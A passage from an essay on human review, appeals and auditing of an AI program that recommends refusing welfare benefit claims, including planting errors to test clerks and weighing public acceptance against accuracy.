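| **Named official who answers** | Procedural | Unknown; who answers makes little difference | It can, if the official has the power to fix faults | The official takes the blame for a system nobody lets them change |
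| **Review before the decision** | Agent, procedural or both | Closes the gap on average, even when brief | Mixed evidence; better when reviewers can check facts | Clerks approve files in seconds |
| **Published performance** | Outcome | Large; cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% adds 28.5 points | Not directly, but outsiders can spot faults | The agency chooses a flattering measure |

The safeguards also depend on each other. An appeal is of little use to someone who hasn't been given the reasons for the decision, and an auditor can't question an official about mistakes that nobody has counted.

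### A benefits agency

Suppose an agency handles 100,000 claims a year. Its AI reads payroll and bank records, decides which payments count as income and compares the total with the limit. It approves 60,000 claims and recommends refusing the other 40,000.

Before any refusal, the agency sends the claimant the income figure and the payments behind it, and gives her two weeks to correct them. Our claimant would see that the agency had counted $2,900 from her former employer as regular monthly income, and she could reply that it was several weeks of overdue wages. This procedure would give her a usable reason and a hearing at little cost.

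Next, a clerk works out her income from the records and her reply before seeing the program's figure, which makes the clerk less likely to anchor on it. Confirming the program's figure takes the same effort as overturning it, because in both cases the clerk enters a figure and lists the payments that count. At ten minutes each, 40,000 reviews would take about 6,700 hours a year, or the work of four or five full-time clerks.

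Which cases clerks review matters as much as who the clerks are. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, argues that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers, though its experiment covered only one model and one task and did not observe any reviewers. If the agency sent clerks only the cases with low confidence scores, they might never see the overdue wages, since a program can be wrong with a high score. Here, clerks see every recommended refusal. They also see a random sample of approvals, because someone who receives too much may later have to repay it.

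If the agency still refuses the claim, the claimant can appeal to a tribunal that has the power to overturn the decision and had no part in making it. She automatically receives:

- the income figure, the limit and the rule that connects them
- copies of the payroll and bank records
- a list showing how the program and the clerk each treated every payment
- a form on which she can change an entry and see the new result
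- the deadline, and contact details for a free adviser

The head of claims answers for the program, the clerks and the company that supplies the software. *Beyond accuracy* recommends recording who justifies an assessment, who can scrutinise it and what triggers action, and notes that one public body may do both the justifying and the scrutinising. The agency would then be judging itself, so here an outside auditor does the scrutinising and reports to a parliamentary committee. The head of claims must also be able to change the rules or switch the program off. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a similar condition for attributing responsibility, which is that a system's behaviour can be traced to a human who understood and could influence it.

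When an appeal exposes a fault, the head has to find other claims with the same fault and reopen them. People who were paid late and never appealed would then get their money too.

### How to tell whether the review is real

The obvious measure is the overturn rate, the share of recommended refusals that clerks reverse. On its own, it can mean almost anything. Suppose clerks overturn 2%. The program may be wrong 2% of the time, with clerks catching every mistake, or it may be wrong 20% of the time, with clerks catching a tenth. If clerks never overturn a correct refusal,

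overturn rate = share of refusals that are wrong × share of wrong refusals that clerks catch.

To estimate the last term, the auditor can plant errors. Over the year, she adds 300 invented claims that the program has wrongly refused, including some with overdue wages, without telling the clerks which they are. Suppose the clerks catch 210, or 70%, give or take about 5 points for sampling error. Then about 2% ÷ 0.70 = 2.9% of refusals are wrong, or roughly 1,140 of the 40,000. Clerks catch 800 of these and miss about 340, which the agency wouldn't know about without the planted errors.

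If the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones, the estimate will overstate how many real errors the clerks catch. To check for this, the auditor should also have a separate team redo some of the refusals that clerks confirmed. Rechecking can't replace planting, because redoing 500 confirmed refusals would turn up only four or five missed mistakes, too few to judge the clerks by. Clerks may also reverse correct refusals, so the auditor should plant some correct ones as well.

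Review time is easier to record but also easier to fake. If nobody can add up a payroll record in under four minutes and half the reviews last thirty seconds, those reviews are not genuine checks. Long reviews prove less, since a clerk can leave a file open without reading it. A log of which records the clerk opened is a useful check on both short and long reviews.

The share of appeals that succeed also needs careful interpretation. A high share suggests that clerks are missing mistakes, while a low one may mean that the clerks are careful or that claimants can't get the evidence they need.

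Because each clerk sees one file at a time, none of these measures would reveal that the program refuses seasonal workers twice as often as others with the same income. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which offers a framework for planning oversight, illustrates this with an AI that evaluates job applicants. Its overseer has to assess the AI's results for individuals, check whether it works properly for groups, and look for discrimination. The paper lists the risk that problems go unnoticed because there are too many applicants and too little time. In the benefits agency, the auditor's staff should compare groups instead of leaving this to the clerks.

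The agency and the auditor should agree in advance on what happens when results are bad. For example, if clerks catch fewer than 80% of planted errors in a year, the agency would have to stop using the program's recommendations to refuse claims until the review improves. The 70% catch rate in the example would trigger this. The threshold is a political choice about how many wrongly refused claimants a country will tolerate.

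### Should public acceptance guide the design?

Claimants would notice the early message, the letter and the appeal. They wouldn't notice the planted errors unless the agency published the results, and a report that clerks had missed 90 of 300 might alarm them. Waldman and Martin's respondents considered programs less legitimate when they read of higher error rates, so an agency that wants approval has a reason not to measure its mistakes.

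In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues that regulators should seek public belief in an authority's right to govern for its own sake, as well as good performance. Social media let far more people publish and find an audience, yet many still questioned the right of a few companies to set the rules for speech. Abiri thinks even a perfectly benevolent AI could provoke a crisis if people did not recognise its authority. He wants rules to come from institutions that a community already accepts, in a form its members understand, with credible review of decisions.

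Whether a lump sum counts as monthly income is a policy question, but if a contractor settled it while writing the program, no minister or legislature approved the answer. If the responsible body adopted and published the rule, that would satisfy Abiri's first demand. It could also improve accuracy, because a welfare adviser who read the rule might notice the problem with overdue wages before the program rejected anyone's claim.

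Green's second criticism is the main counterargument, because visible safeguards can win support for a system that doesn't deserve it. Acceptance can rise without a better result for the people concerned. In an experiment reported in *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Ravi and colleagues, 2026), 181 people considered proposals about work, such as a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour. Some explored a display in which people with different views described their own experiences. Participants who used the display rated the decisions as more legitimate than the others did, although all participants faced decisions that went against their stated preferences.

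Fulay and colleagues want to help people who lose a vote accept the result, which is a reasonable aim in a democracy, since somebody has to lose. The claimant's case is different because she is entitled to the money. If a moving display or a courteous letter persuades her to accept the refusal, she loses money that an appeal would have won her.

Abiri does not defend reassurance of this kind. He writes that law cannot manufacture trust or substitute for safety, and his second look includes remedies that correct both the result and the rule. He also thinks procedure is a limited source of authority. Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about posts, can make those decisions less arbitrary, but it can't explain why Meta should have the power to make them.

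The disagreement is therefore partly about whether to consider effectiveness or acceptance first. An agency could first rule out any review that fails to catch planted errors, then choose the one claimants prefer from the rest. That would prevent it from adopting a thirty-second review just because people like it. But this approach may undervalue a hearing that changes no decisions. If people are owed a chance to speak before an office cuts off their income, the agency should provide one even if it catches no mistakes.

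Low acceptance can also point to mistakes that the measurements miss. If seasonal workers trust the review much less than other claimants, they may have noticed a fault that the auditor didn't think to plant. The agency should recheck the refusals of their claims before it rewrites its letters.
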